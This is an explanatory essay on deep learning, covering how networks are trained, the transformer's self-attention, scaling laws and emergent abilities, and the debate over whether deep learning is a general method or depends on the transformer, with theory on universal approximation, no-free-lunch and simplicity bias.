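# Is deep learning a general learning method, and how much of AI progress depends on the transformer?

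## How deep learning works, and what an architecture is

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which engineers train neural networks with many layers. They give a network many examples, measure how wrong its answers are, and adjust the numbers inside it a little at a time so that the errors shrink. Nobody has to write rules for translating a sentence or recognizing a face. Deep learning became the main approach to image recognition in the early 2010s and to language soon after, and chatbots, coding agents and image generators now all use it. Nearly all large language models, the systems that produce text, also share one network design, the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a machine translation paper by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, introduced the design.

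Many forecasts of AI progress assume that making a neural network bigger and training it on more data with more computing power will let it learn almost anything. The essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* presented a strong version of this view in 2020. Whether this recipe is general is a separate question from whether it needs the transformer, and some terms need defining to keep the two apart.

### Networks, losses and small corrections

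A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero. This function lets later layers build on what earlier layers have computed. Without it, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication.

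A new network starts with random weights and produces nonsense. To improve it, engineers need a single number for how wrong it is, called the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that did come next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for a probability of one. The average loss over many tokens is called the log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss, and lower is better.

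Gradient descent reduces the loss by adjusting the network's weights in small steps. A toy network with one weight, which multiplies its input by that weight, shows how. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and the weight starts at 1, so the network outputs 2 and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error, which near this point is a fall of about 16 for each unit of increase in the weight. Gradient descent raises the weight by a small fraction of that slope. If the fraction is a twentieth, the weight becomes 1.8, the output 3.6 and the error 5.76. Another step brings the weight to 2.28 and the error to about 2.1, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3, the right value. In a real network, gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes every slope in one backward pass through the layers. Vaswani and colleagues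 trained their basic translation model in 100,000 such steps, which took twelve hours on eight chips. Each step used a batch of sentence pairs with about 25,000 tokens of source text.

A network can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorizing them, noise included, and still do poorly on new ones. This is called overfitting, and researchers check for it by measuring the loss on text they kept out of training.

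### Four ingredients

The result of a training run depends on the architecture, the training procedure, the data and the compute. The architecture specifies which computations the layers perform and how information passes between them. The training procedure covers the loss, the size of the steps and the order of the stages. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations the run uses. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated compute for transformers as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. By that estimate, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3 × 10^23 operations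 to train.

When a new model beats an old one, any of the four may be responsible, and usually several have changed at once. Much of the argument about whether progress depends on the transformer is about how much each contributed.

### Three ways of passing information

Architectures differ in their inductive bias, the built-in preference that makes a learner choose one rule over others that fit the same data. A convolutional network, the standard design for images until about 2020, is biased toward local patterns. Its first layer slides small filters over the picture, and each filter responds to a local feature, such as an edge, in a patch of a few pixels. Each later layer applies filters to the output of the one before, so its patches cover more of the picture, and edges combine into corners and corners into shapes. In Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?*,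 Maithra Raghu of Google Brain describes such a network as starting out "very local" and slowly gaining a global view. Two distant parts of the picture affect each other only after enough layers.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time. Take the sentence "The dog chased the ball until it burst." The network keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, its hidden state, and at each word computes a new state from the old state and the new word. By the time it reaches "it", information about "ball" has passed through two further updates and information about "dog" through five. That does little harm over eight words, but over a page, an early detail has to survive hundreds of updates to a list that never gets longer. Training is also harder, because the correction for a late mistake has to travel back through the same steps, shrinking or growing at each one. If each step keeps nine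 tenths of the signal, about 0.003 percent is left after a hundred steps. The LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, eases this with gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new word to add. But an LSTM still has to process the sixth word before the seventh, so it makes poor use of chips built to do thousands of calculations in parallel.

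In a transformer, every position in the sequence can draw directly on every earlier one. From each word the network computes a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. To process "it", the network multiplies the query for "it" by the key of each word so far, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. If "ball" receives 0.7, "dog" 0.2 and the other words share the rest, the new representation of "it" blends their values in those proportions, so it draws mostly on "ball". This operation, called self-attention, is written softmax(QK^T/√d_k)V. The softmax function makes the weights sum to one, and dividing by √d_k, the square root of the length of the keys, stops the scores from growing too large. The original transformer ran eight such comparisons side by side in each layer, followed them with a small ordinary network applied to each position separately, and stacked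 six of these blocks. A mask hides later words, so the prediction of "burst" can rest only on the seven words before it. Since the comparison ignores word order, the network also adds a code for each word's position.

Attention is older than the transformer. Researchers first added it to recurrent translation networks, whose output got sharply worse as sentences got longer, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The transformer, introduced in 2017, dropped the recurrence and kept the attention. A recurrent network needs about a thousand sequential steps to connect the first word of a thousand-word text to the last, while self-attention needs one. But the number of comparisons in self-attention grows with the square of the text's length, and most proposed replacements try to reduce this computation. Gradient descent trains all three kinds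 of network in the same way.

### Pretraining and post-training

Engineers build a modern language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous body of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. No one has to label the text, because the next token is the right answer.

A model fresh from pretraining has been trained to continue text, not to answer questions. Post-training makes it useful, partly through more prediction on a smaller set of good example answers and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and gradient descent makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that this is attractive because it is usually easier to tell whether an output is good than to write a good one from scratch. A program can check a sum or run a piece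 of code, and training with such checks contributed much to the models that reason at length before answering. Post-training changes the training procedure and the data but not the architecture.

### The scaling law

Pretraining loss falls with compute along a strikingly regular curve. Kaplan and colleagues fitted it for language, and Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, extended it to images, video and mathematics with the formula

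L(C) = L_min + a·C^(-b)

Here C is the compute, and L(C) is the loss that a well-chosen model reaches with that much compute. L_min is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because the data are partly unpredictable. For example, several words could follow "The dog chased the", including "cat". The rest of the loss is reducible error, and b sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

If b is 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(-0.1), or about 0.79. Another factor of ten brings it to 0.63 of the original, and a third to 0.50. So halving the reducible error takes about 1,000 times the compute (exactly 2^10, or 1,024). Plotted against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes, the reducible error is a straight line with slope -b.

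Henighan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.1 for small images, 32 pixels on a side. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for language, which means that ten times the compute cuts the loss by only 11 percent, and halving the loss takes a million times the compute. They fitted the language curve without an L_min because their models showed no sign of nearing one, although they were sure that it exists. So nobody knew how much of the language loss was reducible.

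The loss is a poor measure of how useful an improvement is, so these numbers do not necessarily point to stagnation. Even the last small reductions in loss may matter a good deal. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to classify photographs, classification kept improving with model size even after the loss on the original task had nearly flattened out.

The curve is fitted to training runs, and it depends on how those runs were done. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into a larger model, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the schedule of step sizes,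 which Kaplan's team had kept the same for short and long runs. To test their finding, they trained Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. Both models were transformers, and the gain came from dividing the compute differently between model size and data.

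### Why the line does not date abilities

The loss curve can look smooth even when a model acquires abilities one by one, in sudden jumps, because the loss is an average over every kind of token. Suppose that adding three-digit numbers matters for one token in 10,000, and that learning to do it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.0005, which is too small to notice on the plot.

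*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it, large models have it, and it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) concluded that, in practice, a lab paying for a larger model is "buying a mystery box" because it can be confident of getting something valuable but has little idea what.

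*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the mechanism. It tracks small transformers of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, during training, with ten random starting points for each size. One test was whether a model could continue a string that had already appeared in its prompt. The probability of the right token stayed near zero for a long time, then rose sharply at a point that depended on the random start. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, while all ten did at each of the two largest sizes, and larger models learned sooner on average. The jump came when a few attention heads (single comparison units) began to attend to the right tokens. Copying their attention patterns into a checkpoint saved just before the jump produced most of the ability early. The timing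 may differ in frontier models, since these models are tiny by current standards and the tests mostly used single prompts, but the argument from averages holds at any size.

Some of the jumps are an effect of scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and earns credit only when all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1 percent of such problems, one that is right 90 percent of the time solves 35 percent, and one that is right 99 percent of the time solves 90 percent, so steady improvement looks like a leap. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) added that the early studies had plotted only a handful of models. With many more models, abilities that had seemed sudden followed smooth S-curves, and results from weak models predicted those of strong ones well. This is a serious objection to calling abilities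 unpredictable in principle. But the predictions relied on models' scores on other benchmarks, so they don't show that the straight line relating loss to compute is enough to predict abilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still counted reliable prediction of task performance as an open problem.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) proposes that the training data determine a curve of abilities, the loss determines where a model falls on that curve, and the scaling law determines how much compute it takes to get there. When models were trained on the same body of text, those with the same loss had similar abilities, even when the researchers varied the architecture at random. If that holds widely, a better architecture mostly reduces the compute needed to reach the same abilities.

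### Two questions

The claim that deep learning is general means that it can learn almost any task, given enough data, compute and tuning, whatever the architecture. The claim would be false if there were important tasks that no network learned by gradient descent, whatever its size or architecture.

The architecture claim is that AI progress depends on the transformer in particular and would stall if the transformer reached a limit. This claim would be false if another design could take over, or if several others already perform about as well.

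A person can believe that deep learning is a general learning method without believing that AI progress depends heavily on the transformer, or the reverse, but a good deal of the evidence doesn't separate the two claims. Henighan and colleagues found the same scaling curve in language, images, video and mathematics, which is strong evidence of something general. But they used a transformer every time, so their result doesn't show whether the generality comes from deep learning or from the transformer.

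## The argument that the method outlives its architectures

Since 2012, fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and attention-based networks, all trained by gradient descent, have each produced results that surprised specialists. People who consider deep learning a general learning method infer that these results depend mostly on the training method and that one architecture can replace another.

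### Three statements of the claim

The best-known statement of this argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concluded that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge. In his account, researchers build their knowledge of a problem into a program, which improves for a while and then levels off. A simpler approach that can use far more computation then overtakes it. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling price of computation. Suppose expert knowledge makes a chess program as strong as a plain program with ten times the compute. If the price of compute halves every two years, the plain program reaches the expert program's starting strength on the same budget in under seven years.

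This arithmetic isn't enough, because the expert program gets cheaper compute too. Sutton's argument also needs his claim that human knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra compute less useful to it. He cites a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defense research agency, in which statistical speech recognizers beat ones built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In chess, deep search beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, and in computer vision learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

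Only some of these winners used deep learning. Sutton says learning played no big role in the 1997 chess program, and the statistical speech recognizers used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate the probability of each step. Deep learning later replaced those recognizers. The Bitter Lesson therefore favors whatever method uses compute best, and deep learning may not remain the method that does. Sutton also estimates, in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence.

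*The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, holds that intelligence is simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a large enough scale. Gwern wrote it in response to GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do so.

Gwern's conjectured explanation is that networks lower their loss in the easiest way available until the training data make that way ineffective. For example, a table of every sum of two six-digit numbers would have about 800 billion entries, more than four for each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. A procedure for adding digits and carrying takes up a tiny fraction of that space. When a network sees few sums, storing them lowers the loss fastest. When it sees enough of them, the stored sums cover a shrinking share of the examples,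 and learning the procedure becomes the easier way to keep improving.

This explanation does not involve attention. Gwern also draws his examples from other architectures, including a recurrent network that worked out the properties of a robot hand while controlling it. Agents trained on a few hundred levels of a video game got worse at unseen levels, but with thousands of levels they began to generalize. Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, whom the essay quotes, found that learning to learn appeared in every architecture his team used, provided the system had a memory and trained on a series of related tasks. But the explanation covers only why a general rule would be useful, not whether gradient descent will find it in every architecture with reasonable resources. The jumps that Baherwani and colleagues traced came from attention heads, which an ordinary LSTM lacks.

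Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, makes the broadest claim. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) credits deep learning with bringing humanity to the threshold of superintelligence, possibly within a few thousand days. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts intelligence age will bring next leap*, he describes "an algorithm that could really, truly learn any distribution of data", along with the rules that produce the data, and says it improves with more compute and data to a "shocking degree of precision". If this claim about the training method were literally true, the choice of architecture would affect only how much compute and data the method needed.

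### The record since 2012

The table gives the results that people most often cite, with the architecture behind each.

| Result | Architecture | What it learned from | Later architecture for the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 2012 | Fully connected layers | Transcribed recordings | Recurrent networks, then transformers |
| AlexNet, image recognition, 2012 | Convolutional | 1.2 million labeled photographs | Deeper convolutional networks, then transformers |
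| English–French translation, 2014 | LSTM | 12 million sentence pairs | Transformer |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Convolutional | Human games, then games against itself | Deeper convolutional network |
| Transformer, translation, 2017 | Self-attention | Sentence pairs | Improved transformers |
| AlphaFold 2, protein structure, 2020 | Attention with built-in geometry | About 170,000 known structures | Attention with a diffusion stage |
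| Image diffusion models, from 2020 | Mostly convolutional | Images, later with captions | Transformer |

AlexNet showed the value of deep learning for vision in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its top five guesses missed the right label for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. A 2014 translation system used one LSTM to turn an English sentence into a list of 8,000 numbers and another to write the French from that list. It slightly beat an established system built from tables of phrases.

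The Go programs show how much the training signal can change while the type of network stays the same. AlphaGo began by imitating human moves. Znews' *AI làm chao đảo bàn cờ vây*, a Vietnamese account, reports that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, received only the rules, played against itself, and after about three days beat the earlier version 100 games to none. AlphaZero then learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way, and MuZero did so without being told the rules.

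Diffusion is a training procedure rather than an architecture. Engineers add random noise to a picture and train a network to predict the noise. To generate a picture, they start from pure noise and have the network remove a little at a time. The first successful versions used a convolutional network with some attention layers. Engineers later replaced that network with a transformer and kept the procedure.

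All of these systems trained a network of many layers by using gradient descent to reduce a loss, with slopes computed by backpropagation. Nearly everything else changed, including the choice of loss, the data, the chips and many tricks for keeping training stable. For example, researchers pretrained the 2012 speech networks one layer at a time before the main training, a step that others soon dropped. The last column of the table is the best evidence for the general claim because the task stays the same. In speech, vision, translation and image generation, engineers changed the architecture but kept gradient descent, and results improved.

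Several of the systems also had large parts that were not learned. The 2012 speech recognizers kept the hidden Markov models and used the network to score sounds for them. AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, and AlphaFold 2 began by looking up related proteins in a database. AlphaFold 2 also fits Sutton's argument poorly, because its designers built in facts about geometry, such as the constraint that the distances among any three points must be able to form a triangle, when they could have used a more general network with more compute. AlphaFold 3, in 2024, dropped some of that built-in geometry, which fits his argument better. But the version with more human knowledge had led for more than three years, which is a long time for anyone trying to forecast AI.

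### A weak hypothesis and a strong one

AI safety researchers discussing GPT-3 in 2020 distinguished two versions of the scaling hypothesis. Under the weak version, performance on an unsolved task will improve if engineers increase the data and the size of the model and tune the training, without inventing a fundamentally new algorithm. There are exceptions, such as a single-layer network that engineers only make wider. Otherwise the weak version is fairly uncontroversial, and the record above supports it for many architectures.

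The strong hypothesis says that there is a task whose solution would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, and that enlarging an already known architecture and its data will solve that task within a reasonable time and budget. It also requires that the architecture be easy to enlarge and that more data for the task be easy to get. Enlarging an architecture is rarely a problem, so the other conditions are the harder ones to meet. In 2020, predicting text was the leading candidate for the task, because predicting it well enough seems to require understanding nearly everything people write about, and the internet supplies the data.

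The scaling law shows how much the two hypotheses differ. Suppose the reducible error of three architectures falls with compute at exponents of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. All three improve with every increase in compute, so all three satisfy the weak hypothesis. Halving the error takes 32 times the compute for the first architecture, about 1,000 times for the second and about a million times for the third. A company might manage the first increase in a year or two, but no company could soon afford the last. The weak hypothesis puts almost no constraint on architecture because it doesn't specify the exponent, while the strong hypothesis depends on it.

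A constant compute disadvantage matters much less than one that grows with scale. If an architecture needs ten times the compute of its rival at every size, and the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it trails by about 20 months. Some expected recurrent networks to have a constant disadvantage of this kind against transformers. Others thought that recurrent networks were starting to gain much less from added size at around 100 million parameters, which would make the gap grow without limit. Experiments have since confirmed that transformers need much less compute than LSTMs to reach the same loss, though the size of the gap depends on the scale at which it is measured.

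Results since 2020 have supported the strong hypothesis more than its critics expected, although it needs amending to account for a change in the training task. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the news site Transformer, credits much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Models still get most of their knowledge from next-token prediction. The labs therefore kept the architecture and added a second task. This supports the general claim but doesn't show whether another architecture would have worked as well.

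### How much the record can prove

A list of successes is a selected sample. Researchers could have produced these seven famous results with a method that works on nearly every problem, or by trying 140 problems with a method that works on one in twenty, and nobody has kept a list of the failures. The successes also come mostly from fields that suit the method. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, points out that coding, mathematics and weather forecasting all offer plentiful data, fast feedback and clear right and wrong answers. The same is true of most of the table. A Go program can play itself millions of times and learn after each game who won, and AlphaFold 2 was trained on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. The record gives much less reason to expect success where feedback is slow or messy,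 as in the article's example of curing cancer.

This objection doesn't apply to some of the evidence, because people chose the test before they knew the result. Go was a standard example of a game computers would not master soon. According to Znews, even optimistic experts expected no solution before the 2020s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom guessed around 2022. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law before GPT-3, and GPT-3's loss followed it. Mathematics has been an even harder test. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Three years earlier, according to The Korea Times, the company was describing its models as good at grade-school math. These cases deserve more weight than the familiar list, although they are all problems with clear answers.

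Selection affects the list of architectures too. *Beyond Transformer* (2026), from the newsletter TheSequence, describes the transformer as the winner of a "hardware lottery" because self-attention suited the graphics chips of the late 2010s so well. On other chips, a different design might have won. An architecture can also look like a failure because nobody tried hard enough to make it work. Many researchers gave up on GANs, which generate images by training two networks against each other, as too unstable to scale, but in 2023 a team trained one with a billion parameters that worked well. Failed architectures are therefore weaker evidence against deep learning being a general method, and the transformer's success is weaker evidence that progress requires transformers.

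The other difficulty is that each replacement had to be invented, and nobody could have scheduled that. Even if gradient descent will work with the next architecture, someone has to find that architecture first. Researchers disagree about what would have happened without the transformer, and no experiment can settle the question. Some think OpenAI would have paid for a recurrent GPT-3 and gained little from it, recurrent language models would have stayed small, and the field would have settled down as a mature technology. Others think somebody would soon have dropped the recurrence, since researchers had been adding attention to LSTMs since 2014.

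*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, tries to estimate how long the next advance as important as the transformer or deep learning will take to arrive. It dates neural networks to the 1950s, networks with several layers to 1967, modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017. It then applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably last. If the transformer has gone a years without an equally important successor, the chance that it goes at least t more is a/(a + t). It has gone nine years, so the median wait is nine more years, with a one in four chance of three years or less. Deep learning has gone 16 years, so the median wait for an advance that large is 16 more years, with a one in four chance of about five years or less.

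This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that needing a new idea puts AGI safely out of reach. It is weaker as support for steady progress, because the same formula gives a one in ten chance of waiting 81 years or more. The formula also assumes that 2026 is an arbitrary moment in the transformer's period of dominance. The essay argues that the growing number of researchers should shorten the wait, and that progress would then resume where it left off because the labs already own the computers. The labs do have the compute, but they may lack the data. Some startups are building world models, which learn to predict how an environment responds to actions. These models need first-person video of ordinary tasks, and the publication Transformer reports that companies are paying people to film themselves doing laundry.

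The general claim can also become impossible to refute. Because it holds only "given enough data, compute and tuning", a believer can answer any failure by saying there was not yet enough. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* jokes, with what it admits is slight exaggeration, that the answer to whatever AI can't do is that the Bitter Lesson hasn't reached it yet. *Will scaling work*, written eight months after GPT-4 came out, makes a more careful version of this argument. It argues that the lack of public evidence that synthetic data worked at scale did not show that it couldn't, because labs had only just obtained models good enough to try it. That was reasonable at the time, and it becomes a bad argument only if the missing evidence is never counted against the claim, however much time passes.

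The term "deep learning" also covers a wide range of systems. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI, but the alternative he proposes is itself a deep network. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, is betting on reinforcement learning without human data, again with deep networks. If either succeeds, the claim that deep learning is a general method would still stand, even though the bet on language models would have failed. Systems that combine a neural network with hand-written logical rules are harder to classify. Someone could count them as deep learning because AlphaGo also combined networks with a search program, but the claim would then cover almost any software that contains a neural network.

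### What would count against each claim

A test of the claim that deep learning is a general learning method needs terms fixed in advance. A fair definition of deep learning would require that gradient descent set the weights of a many-layered network and that this network perform most of the task. The test task should have plentiful data, and people or some other program should already do it well, so that unpredictable data can't explain a failure. If several different architectures stopped improving well short of the level already reached while researchers raised the compute a thousandfold, that would be strong evidence against the general claim. The failure of one architecture would be evidence only against that architecture. If a rival method overtook deep learning in field after field, as deep learning overtook hidden Markov models, that would remove most of the reason for basing forecasts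 on deep learning, even though it would not show that networks can't learn those tasks.

The architecture claim would be false if a model without self-attention matched the best transformers across a wide range of tasks with the same data and compute, or if transformers stopped improving while another design kept improving. The claim would gain support if transformers stopped improving and well-funded labs spent years on alternatives without finding a better one. Neither of the last two scenarios has happened at the frontier, because transformers still improve with scale.

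The continued use of transformers is weak evidence either way. A prediction question, *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use*, asks whether someone from 2017 would recognize the best models of 2027 and 2030 as improved transformers. TheSequence observes that almost every frontier model of 2026 still contains a transformer, while the headline gains come from sources such as better data, reinforcement learning and tool use. A "yes" in 2030 could mean that nothing else works, or that several designs work equally well and nobody wanted to rebuild the software. A "no" would be much more informative, provided that progress had continued. It would still need checking, because the question counts diffusion models as a new architecture, and a diffusion model can contain a transformer.

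## What theory says about general learning methods

Past successes can't show how well deep learning would do on tasks that nobody has tried, but theorems can cover such tasks in advance. According to the universal approximation theorem, a neural network can represent almost any function. But according to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Neither theorem settles whether deep learning is a general method, because that depends on which problems the world contains and which solutions training tends to find.

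### What a network can represent

George Cybenko proved a version of the universal approximation theorem in 1989, and Kurt Hornik proved a broader one in 1991. They showed that for any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, some network with a single layer between its input and output stays within that margin of the function over the whole range.

A function of one input shows why. A single unit can produce something very close to a step, an output that jumps from 0 to 1 at a chosen point. Subtracting a step at 0.31 from a step at 0.30 leaves a bump between the two points, and the output weights set its height. A hundred such bumps, made from 200 units, cover the range from 0 to 1. If the function never changes faster than its input does, the bumps match it to within about 0.01. The same method needs 10,000 bumps for two inputs and 10^20 for ten, and a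 small photograph has thousands. Other constructions need far fewer units for many functions, but the theorem gives no practical limit on how many units a network may need.

The theorem also concerns only whether suitable weights exist. Gradient descent might never find them, or might need more examples than anyone has. A lookup table can also represent any function on a finite list of inputs, but it is useless for an input that isn't on the list. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) discusses a 2016 experiment in which convolutional networks learned to match photographs with random labels. Networks of the same kind, trained on the true labels, classified new photographs well. Since these networks could also fit random labels, the range of functions they can represent can't explain why they predicted well.

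### Why every learner is right half the time

The no-free-lunch theorem is about unseen examples. Suppose a task has four possible inputs, each labeled 0 or 1. The learner sees three of the inputs with their labels and has to predict the label of the fourth.

| Input | Label the learner sees | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | None | 1 | 0 |

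Two functions fit the three labels: OR, which is 1 if at least one bit is 1, and XOR, which is 1 if exactly one bit is. A learner that answers 1 for the missing input is right if the true function is OR, and one that answers 0 is right if it is XOR. Every other way of labeling the three visible inputs also leaves two candidates, so the 16 possible functions fall into eight pairs. Any learner is right about the missing input for exactly one function in each pair, and so for half of the 16 functions.

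David Wolpert proved the general result in 1996. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, every learner averages 50 percent accuracy on unseen examples over all problems with two possible labels. That includes gradient descent, a coin toss, and a learner that always gives the opposite of gradient descent's answer.

The theorem's result depends entirely on giving every function equal weight in the average. It therefore doesn't rule out a general method for real problems, although people often cite it to argue that each kind of problem needs a specially designed learner. If OR turns up nine times as often as XOR in the problems people care about, the learner that answers 1 is right 90 percent of the time. A method can be good at real problems in general if its inductive bias matches the functions that occur in them.

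### A built-in preference for simple rules

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data tend to follow simple functions and that neural networks tend to learn such functions. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A string of a million repetitions of "01" has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. Such strings are very rare. The chance that any program can shorten a randomly chosen string by 20 bits or more is at most about one in 500,000.

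A model that predicts data well can be used to compress it. Storing a label of 0 or 1 normally takes one bit, but if a model gives the right label probability p, a standard code needs only −log₂ p bits. If p is always 0.9, then 10,000 labels take about 1,520 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the model. The model therefore compresses the labels if its description is shorter than about 8,480 bits. This means that a model with a short description can't predict incompressible labels well. Goldblum and colleagues used this to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem: with random labels and a large enough dataset, it is overwhelmingly likely that no model of bounded size does appreciably better than guessing.

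Trained networks compressed the real labels of most of the datasets the team tried to well below their original length. In one test, the team took tables of data on subjects like airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network on the pictures. The network predicted well even though the pictures had no local visual patterns for it to find. A mathematical bound based only on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its accuracy.

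Language models showed the same bias toward simplicity. The team generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to them. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got longer, and the bias was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random weights, produced simple sequences far more often than complex ones.

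These results show that simplicity and good prediction go together, but some other property of the networks might explain the good prediction. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by changing the strength of the preference for simple functions. They used functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 seven-bit strings. There are about 3 × 10^38 such functions, and about 2 × 10^19 of them still fit the data after a learner has seen the outputs for 64 strings. Their network, with ten layers of 40 units, can represent all 3 × 10^38 functions.

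The team gave the network random weights 100 million times, without training it, and counted how often each function came up. The chance of getting a particular function with complexity K fell roughly as 2^(−K). Because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, simple functions as a group came up about as often as complex ones. Picking among all functions with equal probability would almost never produce a simple one.

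The team then weakened the preference by drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The network still produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times more often than an average function, but this was no longer enough to offset the huge number of complex ones. The team trained both versions to zero error on 64 inputs and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the weakened version did much worse. On very complex targets both did badly, and a learner with no preference did no better than chance. Fully connected networks trained on small sets of handwritten digits and photographs showed a similar pattern. Because the architecture stayed the same, this is good evidence that the preference causes the success, although the networks were tiny.

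Simplicity also comes with a guarantee. Wilson points to a decades-old type of bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

expected error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the trained model, and n is the number of training examples. If a network trains on 50,000 examples and compresses to 1,000 bits, then with 95 percent confidence its error on new examples from the same source is at most about 8 percentage points above its training error. At 10,000 bits, the gap could be as large as 26 points. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a network with millions of parameters can still have a useful guarantee. For one such network, researchers proved an error rate of at most 16.6 percent on a standard set of photographs in ten classes.

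### Whose bias is it?

Fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers are all biased toward simple functions, and so are some methods outside deep learning. Wilson reproduced the supposedly mysterious behavior of neural networks with a polynomial of degree 150, penalized for using its higher powers. When the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial fits a straight line, but it can also pass through every point of pure noise. Gaussian processes, an older statistical method, also fitted wrongly labeled photographs perfectly and still did reasonably well on new ones.

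Gradient descent doesn't seem to be the main source of the preference. Wilson describes an experiment in which researchers drew random weights until they found some with a low loss, and the resulting networks did about as well on new data as trained ones. Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent reached roughly the functions that random sampling would predict. But they caution that models such as GPT-4 probably depend heavily on other preferences that come from the training procedure.

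So the theory answers the no-free-lunch objection but doesn't explain why deep learning beats other methods that also prefer simple functions. Wilson argues that neural networks do better because they learn their own features from the data and are unusually good at many tasks at once. Mingard and colleagues also think that learned features explain much of the advantage on large datasets, but they say that how this works is only beginning to be understood. Architecture can still matter a good deal. Convolutional networks have a built-in rule that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. Transformers don't, but Wilson reports that transformers trained on pictures can end up following this rule more closely than convolutional networks do. A mild preference that data can override may therefore be better than a strict rule. That would favor flexible designs in general,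 not only the transformer.

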